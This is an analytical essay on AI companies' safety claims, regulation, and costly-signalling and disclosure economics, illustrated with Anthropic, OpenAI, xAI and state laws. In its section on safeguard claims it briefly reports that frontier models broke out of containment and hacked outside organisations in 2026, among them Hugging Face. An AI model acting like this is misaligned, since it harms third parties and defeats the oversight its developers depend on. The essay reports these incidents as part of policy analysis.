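# How AI companies position safety claims against coming regulation and reputational risk

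## What counts as a safety claim, and whom is it meant for?

A safety claim is a public statement by an AI company about the danger of its models, the strength of its safeguards, or what it will do about either. Most come from frontier developers, the companies that train models at or near the highest level of capability. In the United States these are chiefly Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI. For several years no law required these claims. Legislators in the European Union, California and New York have since made some of them mandatory, and Congress is still debating whether to follow. A company that makes safety claims in late 2026 is therefore addressing both the people who write its rules and the people deciding whether to buy from it, invest in it or work for it.

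On 30 November 2026, Dario Amodei announced three delays at Anthropic, the company he runs, which makes the Claude models, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Anthropic had postponed pretraining, the first stage of training, for its next model from November to January. It had paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers, the programs that screen model use for signs of abuse. It had also delayed its own staff's full use of one frontier model while it strengthened monitoring.

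The press sometimes confused the training delay with the release pause. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, reported that a model's release was delayed by six weeks. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, an Associated Press report, and Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* both applied the six weeks to training. The confusion matters because Amodei gave different reasons for the two decisions. He said that no incident or specific concern prompted the training delay, but that the release was paused because the classifiers were not good enough.

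The same essay contains a warning about what AI can do, a promise to stop under certain conditions and an outline for legislation. Together these make four kinds of claim (capability, safeguards, future conduct and policy), and different evidence would count against each.

### What could show a claim to be false

A capability claim concerns what a model can do, and usually what harm it can do. Amodei wrote that AI "is surpassing human capabilities in domain after domain", and Entrepreneur's *Anthropic CEO Says the Company Is Holding Back New AI Models* reported his worry that AI could soon build more powerful AI with no human involvement. Some capability claims are easier to refute by testing than others. If a company says that its model cannot help with a given attack, one demonstration refutes it. The claim that a model can help is harder to refute, because when outside testers fail to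 reproduce the result, a better prompt or better tools might still have worked. Their failure only weakens the claim. A forecast that says "soon" without giving a date is even harder to refute.

METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that measures AI capabilities, made an outside estimate of Anthropic's pace of progress after looking at the company's internal data and interviewing its staff. According to WPXI, it estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on "well specified tasks" about twice as fast as a year earlier. This is not fully independent evidence, because Anthropic invited METR in and supplied the data, but METR could still have arrived at a lower number.

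Some safety claims are about safeguards, where a company says it can contain its models. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, makes such a claim by describing how the company keeps models in sandboxes (sealed test environments) during research, monitors them in internal use and blocks misuse after release. A breach is evidence against this kind of claim. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists hacks of outside organisations by models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google, all of which came to light between July and September 2026. These hacks show that containment failed at the time, but not whether the safeguards described in November are better.

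Anthropic found its own breaches by going back over 141,000 evaluation runs. Google disclosed its three after the *Wall Street Journal* asked. Hugging Face, the AI startup that OpenAI's system broke into, noticed the intrusion about a week before OpenAI announced its part in it. A company that makes a safeguard claim holds much of the evidence that could refute it, so a year without reported breaches proves little. Mathur reported in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Amodei said Anthropic had found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, but an outsider cannot tell whether that is nearly all of them or a small fraction.

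A claim about future conduct takes the form "we will stop if". Amodei says he believes AI can be built safely and that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". The trigger is the company's own belief, so no outside event could show that it had broken the promise. The AI commentator thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objected that Amodei gives no reason to think he would notice and act if safe development became impossible. The claim that Anthropic won't start pretraining before January is much easier to check, because many of its employees will know if it does.

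Conduct claims are most precise when they include a number, but a company can still dispute what the number covers. Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* describes a rule that xAI published in August 2025: it would not deploy a model that lied more than half the time on MASK, a test of honesty. A week later xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, which had scored 71.9%. xAI said the threshold did not apply to a model designed for coding. A company can also present its steps as provisional from the start. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* notes that Amodei offered Anthropic's voluntary measures as experiments, not as permanent commitments, so dropping most of them later would break no promise.

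The last kind is the policy claim, in which a company says it favours a law. Amodei wants legislation built on five principles: risk assessment, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators (outside assessors with continuing access inside a company), limits on AI systems that improve their successors, and control over the pace of frontier AI development. In passages that thezvi quotes, Amodei adds that states should be free to go further than a federal law in most areas, and that obeying the law should not protect a company from being sued.

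A company's statement that it supports regulation can't really be false as an opinion about good policy, but it can be false as a report of what the company wants. The evidence would be in the amendments its lobbyists ask for, its political spending and the easily overlooked work of its trade associations. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, which speaks for its member companies in Washington, asked Connecticut's governor in May 2026 to veto a broad AI law, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). A company could praise regulation under its own name and leave opposition to such an association. It can also endorse a law whose difficult parts are still undecided. Amodei would have an agency block models above certain capability thresholds, but Diario TI points out that he proposes no values for them.

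Whether evidence could refute a safety claim is separate from how much the claim costs to make. A costly signal is one that would be more expensive for a careless company than for a careful one. Outsiders can learn things from such a signal that they may not learn from a claim that is merely checkable.

### Where the claims are written down

Companies collect many of their conduct claims in a safety framework, a published policy that names dangerous capability levels and the safeguards the company will apply at each. Anthropic has its Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI its Preparedness Framework and Google its Frontier Safety Framework. Developers also publish a system card with a particular model, describing its tests, risks and safeguards. Readers can use the card to check whether the company followed its framework, though this can require close reading. Gallagher points to OpenAI's report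 on GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model from February 2026. In the introduction, OpenAI said it was activating the safeguards associated with the model's cyber rating, but on page 29 it acknowledged that the measures might not appear to meet the framework's standard.

Safety frameworks began as voluntary public commitments. In July 2023, the White House announced an early set from Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and Inflection. Ee and O'Brien noted in *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context* that the text left much open. The companies said they would release model weights, the files that make up a trained model, "only when intended", but did not explain how they would decide. They also promised to have testers attack their models, but did not say how the results would affect a launch. At the 2024 Seoul summit, the large American developers went further and promised to maintain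 and follow safety frameworks.

California and New York then wrote that practice into law. The states require a framework, but companies still largely decide what goes into it. Anthropic now has two frameworks, which make different commitments. Its *voluntary commitments* page lists the Responsible Scaling Policy alongside a Frontier Compliance Framework, which Gallagher says the company wrote to satisfy the California law. She calls the compliance framework significantly thinner because it defines tiers of risk but attaches no binding safeguards to them. However, Anthropic says it covers cyber offence and harmful manipulation, which are not among the thresholds listed for the voluntary policy.

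### Who is listening

Lawmakers can pass or reject a light statute, or one modelled on what a company already does. Their mood changed in November 2026. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports Democratic majorities in both houses of the next Congress, promises of subpoenas, and an exit poll in which more than half of voters said that AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice. Regulators later decide whether a framework satisfies the law and whether to seek a penalty, though California's maximum of $1 million per violation is small compared with these companies' revenue.

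Customers give AI companies contracts and access to their systems. Investors provide capital, including the $81 billion Anthropic had just raised in a share offering. For investors, a safety failure is a business risk. In Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky*, the analyst Rolfes lists legal liability, tighter regulation, security costs, slower deployment and lost trust among business customers. Caution can also count against a company. SAN's *Going public puts Anthropic’s safety mission under new pressure* warned before the listing that analysts might judge Anthropic slow and "too safe" if OpenAI released a more powerful chatbot.

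Staff can withhold their labour or resign publicly. Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic engineer, resigned in September 2026 with a public call for a pause in development. Amodei thinks recruits can also influence rivals. He asks people who join Anthropic because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down, and says those companies almost always take more interest in the practice afterwards. He is hardly neutral, and thezvi suggests the signal could mislead because candidates who want to fit in may cite whatever practice they think Anthropic likes to hear about. Rivals can match a commitment, as OpenAI did with embedded evaluators, or use the time to catch up.

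The public can influence the industry through its votes and by giving or withdrawing its general tolerance. In *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report published by ABC News, Sarah Shoker, a former head of OpenAI's geopolitics team, argued that talk of existential risk draws attention away from existing harms, such as the military use of AI. Anthropic replied that it had been calling for regulation for several years, which could be true even if Shoker is right.

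One sentence in Amodei's November essay shows how differently these audiences can read a safety claim. Explaining the pause in releases, he wrote of the misuse classifiers that "they were not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require". A legislator may take this as good news, because the company tested its safeguards, found them inadequate and gave up sales until it could fix them. A bank that already runs Claude may instead worry about the models it is using now, especially as Anthropic had kept releasing models in the preceding months. The sentence gives no ground for that worry, because the standard it refers to is the one for *more capable* models, but a hurried reader will miss that qualification.

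Investors did not look alarmed. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% that day, to $106.45. They were already recovering, so the essay should not be credited with the rise. CNA's *Anthropic hits record high as post-IPO slump fades* describes a rally that started from a low of $73.85 on 25 November, and the price was back to about $92 before Amodei published the essay.

### The rules in view

Some of these claims now fall under a statute, and others were made in anticipation of one. The European dates in the table follow Article 113 of the AI Act, and the New York date comes from Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026).

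| Rule | What it requires | When it applies |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, duties for general-purpose models | Technical documentation and a summary of training content; for models with "systemic risk", also risk assessment, incident reporting and security | Since 2 August 2025; fines from 2 August 2026 |
| California, SB 53 | Large frontier developers must publish a safety framework, follow it and report critical incidents | Since 1 January 2026 |
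| New York, RAISE Act | Frontier developers must publish a safety framework and follow it | From 1 January 2027 |
| US federal proposals | The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) would cover developers that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations | Not law in December 2026 |

SB 53 also forbids certain misleading statements about risk, so the wording of a safety claim can have legal consequences in California. Illinois has its own measure, SB 315.

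The federal row is the least settled. Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, found no comprehensive federal statute in place on 2 December. By then, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026), the administration had produced an executive order, a legislative framework and a draft agency statement, all meant to override state AI laws but none of them a statute.

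The original version of the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July, would have barred states from placing "new substantive obligations" on developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. On 19 November, Trahan published a summary of a new version that would instead set a federal minimum and let stricter state laws stand. Broadband Breakfast reported that the full text of the new version was still unreleased as of 29 November. A company that says it supports a federal standard could therefore mean either version, and the two would leave it with very different obligations in California and New York.

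## When does a safety claim tell outsiders anything?

An AI company can announce that it supports a federal safety standard whether it wants a strict one, a weak one or none at all. Economists call such a statement cheap talk because the company gives up nothing by making it, whether or not it is true. The statement may be honest, but a dishonest company could make it just as easily.

In *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982), Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel worked out how much cheap talk can convey. In their model, a sender knows something that a receiver does not. The sender chooses a message that nobody can check, and the receiver chooses a response. How much the message can convey depends on how far apart their interests are.

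Suppose a model's safety lies somewhere between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. A regulator wants to trust the model exactly as much as it deserves, and the company wants 0.1 more trust than that. The regulator can't rely on precise reports, because if it believed them, a company whose model is at 0.5 would report 0.6. The regulator would learn to subtract 0.1, and the company would then report 0.7.

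A company can give a vague but credible report by saying only whether its model is below or above 0.3. The regulator then sets its trust level at the middle of the reported range, 0.15 or 0.65. A company at 0.3 would like a trust level of 0.4, which is equally far from both, so it gains nothing by lying. Companies below 0.3 prefer the lower trust level, and those above it prefer the higher one. Once the gap in interests reaches 0.25, even a vague report is no longer credible, and the regulator should ignore whatever the company says.

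In this example, the admission is more informative than the reassurance because "below 0.3" narrows the possibilities much further than "above 0.3" does. This is a reason to give some weight to a company's unflattering statements about itself, at least when it makes them to the audience it would most like to reassure.

Rosenstock (2023), in *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics*, takes a harder line on AI developers. She argues that declarations of ethical commitment signal ethical intent only if the companies that make them also reliably behave better. She judges a signal by how easily a company could send it without doing what it stands for. Companies can very easily make most policy claims without acting on them.

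### What a pledge has to cost

Michael Spence described the usual solution for when outsiders can't check a claim directly in *Job Market Signaling* (1973). Employers in his model can't see which applicants are able, but able people find education easier. Employers can then use a degree to identify able applicants, even if they learned nothing from it, because less able people don't find it worth the effort.

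The same logic applies to a safety pledge. It separates careful companies from careless ones when

**cost to a careful company < benefit of being believed < cost to a careless company.**

If the left-hand inequality fails, the careful company won't pledge. If the right-hand one fails, the careless company will pledge too.

The expected penalty for a pledge about future conduct is the chance that the company breaks it, times the chance that outsiders detect the breach, times the penalty for a detected breach. Suppose being believed is worth 100 to a company, outsiders detect half of all breaches, and the penalty for a detected breach is 200. A careful company that expects to break its pledge with probability 0.05 has an expected penalty of 0.05 × 0.5 × 200 = 5. For a careless company with a probability of 0.6, it is 60. Both are below 100, so both companies pledge, and outsiders can't tell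 from the pledge which one is careful.

| Change to the example | Detection | Penalty | Cost to careful company | Cost to careless company | Who pledges |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 200 | 5 | 60 | Both |
| Higher penalty | 0.5 | 400 | 10 | 120 | Careful only |
| Better detection | 0.9 | 200 | 9 | 108 | Careful only |
| Extreme penalty | 0.5 | 5,000 | 125 | 1,500 | Neither |

The pledge becomes informative to outsiders if the penalty doubles, or if the penalty stays the same and the probability of detection rises to 0.9. In this example, the penalty multiplied by the probability of detection must be more than about 167 and less than 2,000. Above that range, even a careful company won't make the pledge, because it might break it by accident.

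The benefit of being believed matters as much as the penalty. If it rises from 100 to 110, better detection no longer deters the careless company, and at 125 neither remedy does. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, describe a related "power shift" problem for governments, in which a penalty that looks large today may look trivial compared with what powerful AI could later bring. They discuss how the United States might reassure its adversaries, but the same arithmetic applies to a company whose market is growing quickly. A pledge that was informative when the company was small can stop being informative as it grows, even if the wording stays the same.

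The table also assumes that outsiders reward every pledge with the full 100, which sceptical outsiders would not do. If they think that half of all companies are careful, and value a pledge in proportion to the chance that a careful company made it, a pledge would be worth only 50 when everyone pledged. That is less than the 60 it costs a careless company in the original example, so some careless companies would drop out, until three in five of the companies still pledging were careful and a pledge was worth exactly 60. Outsiders would then learn a little from a pledge, raising their estimate of the chance that the company was careful from 50% to 60%.

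Companies can also word a promise so that they stand to lose less by making it. Careful and careless companies alike can expect to lose almost nothing by making a promise like Amodei's, to stop if Anthropic's own beliefs change. Disputing what a promise covers, as xAI did, has a similar effect.

The penalty for breaking a promise can shrink after the promise is made. Experiments in *Untying Hands* (2022) showed that a state can reduce the public backlash its opponent faces for backing down, for example by offering reassurance or changing how people see the norms involved. A rival or a government might do the same for an AI company by giving it a respectable reason to abandon a promise. Most of the penalty has to come from customers, investors and staff, whose reactions are harder to predict than a statutory fine.

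### Four kinds of cost

A penalty for breaking one's word is only one kind of cost. *Decoding Intentions* (2023), a report by Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), applies a fuller list to AI. The list comes from the political scientist Kai Quek, whose *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (2020) distinguishes four kinds of cost by whether the sender incurs the cost now or later and whether the final cost depends on the sender keeping its word.

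Tying hands means making a statement that harms the sender later, but only if the sender goes back on it. The worked example above is of this kind. The CSET report's AI example is a public commitment to test and evaluate models. For example, Anthropic publicly says that it tests new models thoroughly before release. If it were caught skipping the tests, having made that statement would add to the embarrassment. The promise puts no extra burden on a company that runs the tests anyway.

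Sunk costs are paid at the start and cannot be recovered. CSET's examples include large investments in testing facilities, and licensing and registration requirements. If a government makes every developer buy the same licence, outsiders can learn something about the government's intentions from the payment, but they can't use it to distinguish one developer from another. A testing facility that a company builds by choice can distinguish it from others, if a careless company would find the expense harder to justify.

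Installment costs fall due in the future whether or not anyone challenges the sender. As examples, CSET suggests sustained verification of AI systems and tools that account for how data centres use AI chips. Quek points out that the sender may stop meeting these costs, in which case the signal also needs tied hands, so that the sender loses something by stopping. Anthropic's voluntary measures of November 2026 have this weakness, because Amodei presented them as experiments. Outsiders can take account of what the company has already done, but have less reason to expect it to continue.

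Reducible costs are paid up front, but the sender can recover them by following through. One of CSET's examples is investment in more interpretable models, whose workings engineers can inspect and understand. The research is expensive, but it makes later safety work cheaper for a company that intends to do it. A company that plans to ignore the findings recovers much less.

CSET's own summary defines costly signals as those for which the sender pays a price if it backs down or fails to deliver. Taken literally, that covers tied hands and perhaps reducible costs, but not sunk or installment costs, which fall on the sender even if it keeps every promise. Someone looking only for penalties would therefore overlook money a company has already spent.

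Quek also tested whether people respond to these costs. In December 2017 he recruited 1,707 American adults online and told them that Country X had threatened war unless Country Z withdrew from a disputed territory. Each participant read about one kind of cost, set at 0, 2 or 10 on a scale up to "extremely costly", then rated from 0 to 6 how likely X was to carry out the threat.

| Kind of cost | When the sender pays | No cost | Low cost | High cost |
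|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk | Now, whatever happens | 3.42 | 2.99 | 4.27 |
| Tied hands | Later, only if it backs down | 4.45 | 4.18 | 4.91 |
| Installment | Later, whatever happens | 4.00 | 3.85 | 4.35 |
| Reducible | Now, but recovered if it follows through | 3.11 | 4.04 | 4.95 |

At the low cost level, only reducible costs made a signal more credible than a free one. Average credibility for the other three kinds was slightly lower than for free signals, though the differences were not statistically significant. Quek suggests that a low-cost signal may reveal that the sender was unwilling to pay for a high-cost one. High installment costs did not clearly improve credibility over free signals either (p = 0.147), which is consistent with people discounting future payments.

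If this holds for AI companies, a modest grant or a small new safety team may win no extra trust. That is very uncertain, because the participants were members of the public judging a threat in an invented dispute, and a safety pledge is closer to reassurance. Yoder (2026), in *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining*, argues that reassurance between states is generally harder than showing resolve, partly because the available signals tend to require large sacrifices even from honest senders. The experiment also measured what people believed, which may differ from what they should have believed.

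### The delayed release of Claude

*Decoding Intentions* itself contains the best-known attempt to apply this theory to an AI company. Anthropic had held back its chatbot, Claude, until another company released a similarly capable product. OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022, and Claude followed in March 2023. Imbrie, Daniels and Toner classed the delay as an installment cost because Anthropic gave up future revenue it could not expect to recover. They thought the delay had made Anthropic's safety commitments more credible by showing that the company was willing to avoid the "frantic corner-cutting" that ChatGPT seemed to have set off.

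They were less impressed by OpenAI. They treated the system card it published with GPT-4 as another attempt to go beyond public statements, but thought the launch of ChatGPT had overshadowed it. They also criticised the hype around ChatGPT and the "race to the bottom" in safety that it may have triggered, according to The Decoder's *Sam Altman's short-lived ouster from OpenAI was boardroom power struggle*.

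The delay may not meet the separating condition. A careless company that held back the same chatbot would have lost about the same revenue. The delay could therefore distinguish Anthropic only if a careful company gets something in return that a careless one doesn't value, such as not having started a race. Outsiders can't observe whether a company values that. They also had to guess at the lost revenue, since nobody knew in 2022 how much a young company's chatbot would earn.

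Toner was a director of the nonprofit that controlled OpenAI when the paper came out in October 2023. The Week's *Who is Helen Toner?* (2023), citing the *New York Times*, says Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told her that the paper was dangerous to the company, especially while the Federal Trade Commission was scrutinising OpenAI. Toner defended it as academic work. Altman wrote to colleagues that "any amount of criticism from a board member carries a lot of weight".

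Signalling theory partly supports him on that point. A rival gains by criticising OpenAI, so people have reason to discount its criticism. A director normally has reasons to protect the organisation she oversees, so people will take her criticism more seriously. This made the paper more damaging to OpenAI, but it does not affect whether the paper was right about Claude.

What happened next is disputed. In an interview reported in *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired* (Hetzner, 2024), Toner said that Altman began lying to other directors to push her off the board. OpenAI did not respond to Hetzner's request for comment. The Decoder relays a similar account from the *New Yorker*, which relied on a source familiar with the events. In a sworn deposition in October 2025, Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder who was also on the board, said he thought it "not far from obviously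 inappropriate" for a director to publish such an article, and that he had at one point supported removing Toner or asking her to leave. His testimony indicates that at least one director had his own objection to the paper, but it does not settle whether Altman misled the others.

A paper on costly signals was not the reason the board dismissed Altman in November 2023. Toner told *The TED AI Show*, Hetzner's source for the interview, that the directors were already talking seriously about firing him when the dispute over the paper arose. Testifying in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, she said a starting point for the decision was Sutskever confiding his own concerns (Fortune, 2026).

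Altman was back within five days, and only one of the four directors who had removed him, Adam D'Angelo, stayed on the new board. Anyone who had trusted an OpenAI promise because those four directors would enforce it had to reconsider. The people in charge of a company can change, and so can their aims, but signalling models usually assume that the sender's character stays the same. Patell and Guest call this problem "type shift".

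### What silence means

Outsiders can also learn from what companies choose to leave out. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each showed in 1981 why a buyer should be suspicious of a seller who keeps quiet about quality. Their argument applies to facts the seller can prove, which it can withhold but not fake.

If every developer has run the same safety test, with scores spread evenly from 0 to 100, outsiders might first assume that a silent company has an average score of 50. Every company above 50 would then publish. The remaining silent companies would average 25, so those above 25 would publish too, and this would continue until only the very worst had any reason to stay silent. Outsiders who follow this reasoning will treat silence as the worst possible news, so companies will publish without a law requiring it.

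This depends on outsiders knowing that the company has a score. Ronald Dye removed that assumption in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (1985). Suppose, in the same example, that only half of the companies have run the test and outsiders can't tell which. A company with a bad score can now hide among those that have none. Companies publish scores above about 41 and withhold lower ones. About three in ten of the silent companies are hiding a result, and the rest never ran the test. Silence is still mildly bad news, but outsiders can't be very confident that any particular silent company is hiding a bad score.

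If outsiders are 90% sure that a company ran the test, the cut-off falls from 41 to about 24. A rule that required every developer to run a named test would therefore make silence more revealing, even if publication stayed voluntary. Without such a rule, a company that expects a bad result has a reason not to run the test.

The containment failures of 2026 show how hard it is for outsiders to tell ignorance from concealment. Before Anthropic reviewed its old evaluation runs, it could have been silent because it did not know about the failures. A company that has not looked for failures can appear the same for months as one that has looked and kept quiet.

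Developers can't easily plead ignorance on some questions. Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models scores developers item by item on what they disclose. The first item in its *Anthropic Transparency Report* is how the company acquired its training data, and Anthropic scored 1 because its Claude 4 system card describes the sources. Every developer knows at least roughly where its data came from, so one that says nothing about it is choosing not to tell. But a developer may not know whether its model would deceive a user in a situation nobody has tested.

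People may also have a financial reason to stay silent. Hetzner describes an OpenAI exit agreement under which departing staff risked losing their vested equity if they disparaged the company. Altman said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's equity and that the provision should not have been there. While it was in place, outsiders would have been wrong to take former employees' silence as a sign that they had no complaints. Daniel Kokotajlo, a safety researcher, gave up his equity so that he could speak freely, which made his later criticism more credible than the same criticism from someone who had risked nothing.

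Companies can also have more respectable reasons for silence. Publishing exactly how a model carries out a cyberattack could help attackers, and CSET acknowledges that transparency can conflict with privacy and security. The disclosure argument also works only if everyone agrees on what counts as good news. Evidence that a model is extremely capable may please an investor and alarm a regulator. A company that doesn't disclose its model's capabilities might therefore be hiding a weak model from the investor or a dangerous one from the regulator.

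### When caution pays

All of this assumes that outsiders can tell what a company gives up by an act. They often can't, because the act may also bring in money. For example, in the Washington Examiner's *Security expert* (2026), a critic says that Anthropic's warnings about the model it withheld in April 2026 are hype designed to help it corner the market.

A side benefit can stop a pledge from distinguishing a careless company from a careful one. In the worked example, with the penalty at 400, pledging costs the careless company 120 and being believed gains it only 100, so it doesn't pledge. Now suppose the pledge also brings 30 in publicity, whether or not anyone believes it. The net cost falls to 90, so the careless company pledges too. Any side benefit above 20 has this effect. An outsider who knows only about the cost of 120 will think the pledge still distinguishes the two companies.

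A profitable safety measure can still tell outsiders something about a company, as long as a careless company could not have made the same profit in the same way. Yoder stresses that a credible signal has to be costly to a dishonest sender but need not be costly to an honest one. Critics who show that a safety measure was good for business therefore still need to show that a careless company could have profited from it just as much.

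Anthropic holds a certificate under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for how organisations manage AI, and describes it as independent validation. The certificate is informative if a careless company would have to rebuild its internal processes to pass the audit, but not if it could pass by writing better documents. The certificate may well help Anthropic win corporate customers, but winning them doesn't show which is the case. The audit's failure rate, and what auditors found at companies that later had serious incidents, would be much better evidence.

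The same question applies to the delayed release of Claude. A reputation for caution helps a company sell to banks and recruit worried researchers, even if the company doesn't care much about safety. But in 2022 such a company would certainly have lost months on the market in exchange for a reputation that might never be useful. That trade would have looked worse then than it does now, when Anthropic's reputation is clearly worth a lot. The delay is therefore somewhat better evidence of concern for safety than a similar delay in 2026 would be, but it is still weak evidence because outsiders don't know what Anthropic's managers expected at the time.

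Yoder also notes that a receiver often can't tell which of the sender's concerns lies behind a cooperative act, and that senders with something to hide will encourage the more flattering interpretation. He adds that a rising state may cooperate only because others still constrain it, so its good behaviour now is weak evidence of what it will do once it is stronger. An AI company that is waiting for a law to pass or trying to catch up with a rival is similarly constrained. Its conduct is better evidence of its intentions when caution would lose it a customer or a competitive lead, and when nobody could force it to behave well.

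Such occasions may be rare, and a careful company can't always take them. Rosenstock observes that easy signals require little change in behaviour, while demanding ones may be incompatible with competitive success. A well-funded developer can survive postponing a model for six weeks, but a smaller one might lose its investors, so it may send no demanding signal, however careful it is.

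## Why promise safety before a law requires it?

A company that makes a voluntary safety promise gives up money, time or freedom of action before any law requires it to. Economists have long asked why companies do this, mostly by studying pollution, and have several rival answers. A company may want to prevent a law, supply the template for one, raise its competitors' costs, show regulators that compliance is affordable, or earn lighter scrutiny. It may also be sincerely worried about the harm. A company can have several of these motives at once, but they lead to different behaviour when lawmakers propose binding rules.

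### Heading off a law

Pre-emption by self-regulation is the use of voluntary measures to prevent, delay or weaken a law. (It is different from federal pre-emption, in which a federal law displaces state laws.) *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 2000) treats self-regulation as a way to discourage the public from lobbying for a law. Organising and lobbying are expensive, and if companies make some of the improvements voluntarily, campaigners may decide that a law would no longer gain them enough to justify the effort.

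Suppose a law would cost a company 100 and has a 0.6 probability of passing, so the expected cost is 60. A voluntary programme would cost 30 and cut that probability to 0.2. If the law passes anyway, the company pays for both. Its expected cost with the programme is therefore 30 + 0.2 × 100 = 50, and it makes the promise. More generally, a promise pays when

**cost of the programme < fall in the law's probability × cost of the law.**

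| Outlook for the law | Probability without programme | Probability with programme | Expected cost without | Expected cost with | Does the company promise? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likely, but avoidable | 0.6 | 0.2 | 60 | 50 | Yes |
| Unlikely | 0.3 | 0.1 | 30 | 40 | No |
| Almost certain | 0.95 | 0.85 | 95 | 115 | No |

If this is why companies make promises, they should make more of them when a law is near but they can still stop it, and weaken them when the threat recedes. A company that started its programme when the law was likely may later be in the second row, where dropping the programme costs less (30) than keeping it (40).

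The example assumes that the costs add, but in practice some of the voluntary work might count towards compliance. If all of it did, the law would cost only another 70 when it passed, and the expected cost with the programme would be 44 in the first row and 37 in the second. The company would have a stronger incentive to promise in the first row, but still wouldn't promise in the second.

Companies in the same industry can also leave the work to each other. Suppose four companies face the law, and each one's programme costs 30 and cuts the law's probability by 0.1. If all four take part, the probability falls from 0.6 to 0.2 and each has an expected cost of 50. If one drops out while the others continue, the probability is 0.3, but that company pays for no programme, so its expected cost is only 30. *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* (Lenox, 2004)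 lists this free-riding as one of three challenges to self-regulation, along with adverse selection, where poor performers join to hide among good ones, and moral hazard, where members stop making an effort once they have joined.

Maxwell and colleagues found some evidence of pre-emption in data on toxic chemicals. They used membership of conservation groups as a proxy for the threat of regulation, and found that companies cut their releases when the threat grew. The proxy is imperfect because conservation groups can also pressure companies directly, for example by organising boycotts.

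Voluntary programmes can also appear when no law is likely. Lyon (2000), in *Self-Regulation, Taxation and Public Voluntary Environmental Agreements*, argues that governments may use voluntary agreements as a weak tool when political opposition makes an environmental tax infeasible. A company that signs such an agreement hasn't prevented the tax, which would not have passed anyway. A claim that a promise stopped a law therefore needs evidence that the law could otherwise have passed.

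### When a company wants the law

A company that expects a law no matter what it does can still try to influence what the law requires. Lawmakers who lack time or expertise may copy an existing practice, and a company that already follows it will have little to change. California and New York did something like this when they made safety frameworks a legal requirement.

Denicolò (2008), in *A signaling model of environmental overcompliance*, describes an older case, drawing on research by J. Brown. The oil company Arco developed a cleaner petrol in the 1980s and asked California's Air Resources Board to base the state's 1996 performance standards on it. The refiners' trade association strongly opposed the new rules, but Arco, its largest member, supported them.

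Arco may also have hoped that the rules would hurt its competitors. In *Raising Rivals' Costs* (1983), Steven Salop and David Scheffman explained that a company can profit from measures that raise its rivals' production costs, such as regulation. The company can gain even if its own costs rise, as long as its rivals' costs rise enough.

In one of Denicolò's examples, a new law increases the leading company's profit even though it also raises that company's costs. Two companies sell the same product, and each earns a profit of 100 (his figures, rescaled). The law then adds 12.5 to the leader's cost per unit and 37.5 to its rival's, on a separate scale where 100 is the most any customer would pay. The rival sells much less, and the price rises from about 33 to 50. The leader's profit rises to about 127, while its rival's falls to about 14. In this model, the leader gains whenever its cost advantage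 over the rival (25 here) is larger than its own cost of complying (12.5). Customers pay for much of the leader's gain through the higher price.

A leader in this position gains from the law even if compliance is expensive, so its claim that compliance is affordable is weak evidence by itself. Denicolò's solution is for the company to send a costly signal by complying early at its own expense.

In the example, the leader's own compliance cost is either zero or 12.5, and the regulator doesn't know which. If it is zero, the leader loses nothing by complying early. If it is 12.5, the leader's profit falls from 100 to about 56 while it complies alone, and it can recover the loss only once the law is in force and raises its profit to 127. Ignoring discounting, recovery takes about 1.65 times as long as the early compliance lasted.

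If the law will be short-lived, a leading company complies early only if its costs are low, so the regulator can trust early compliance as a sign of low costs. If the law will last longer, a leader with high costs may comply early too. The regulator may then underestimate the cost and impose a law that does more harm than good. When a company has little to gain from a rule afterwards, its early compliance is therefore better evidence that the rule is affordable.

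DuPont is Denicolò's other real case. By the mid-1980s it had broken with an alliance of companies that made chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals that damage the ozone layer, and was lobbying for tighter limits on their use. DuPont held patents on substitutes and gained substantial market power when the limits came in. In California, Brown found that the refining industry became more concentrated after the petrol rules, so Arco may have gained similarly. Neither case shows which motive mattered most, because a company that already has the cleaner product can at once supply the template, show that it is affordable and hurt its rivals.

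The order of events doesn't show why a company promised safety either. Denicolò points out that when a law follows a voluntary measure, the company may have tried to prevent the law and failed, or it may have succeeded in weakening it. Lobbying records are more useful, because a company that wants to head off a law would prefer no law, whereas one that is trying to show that compliance is affordable may lobby for a stricter one.

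### Lighter scrutiny and sincere concern

A company that already deals with inspectors may volunteer a safety promise in the hope of gentler treatment. The regulator can also benefit, because it can spend more time on other companies. Only the regulator has to know about the promise, so the company has little need to advertise it to customers.

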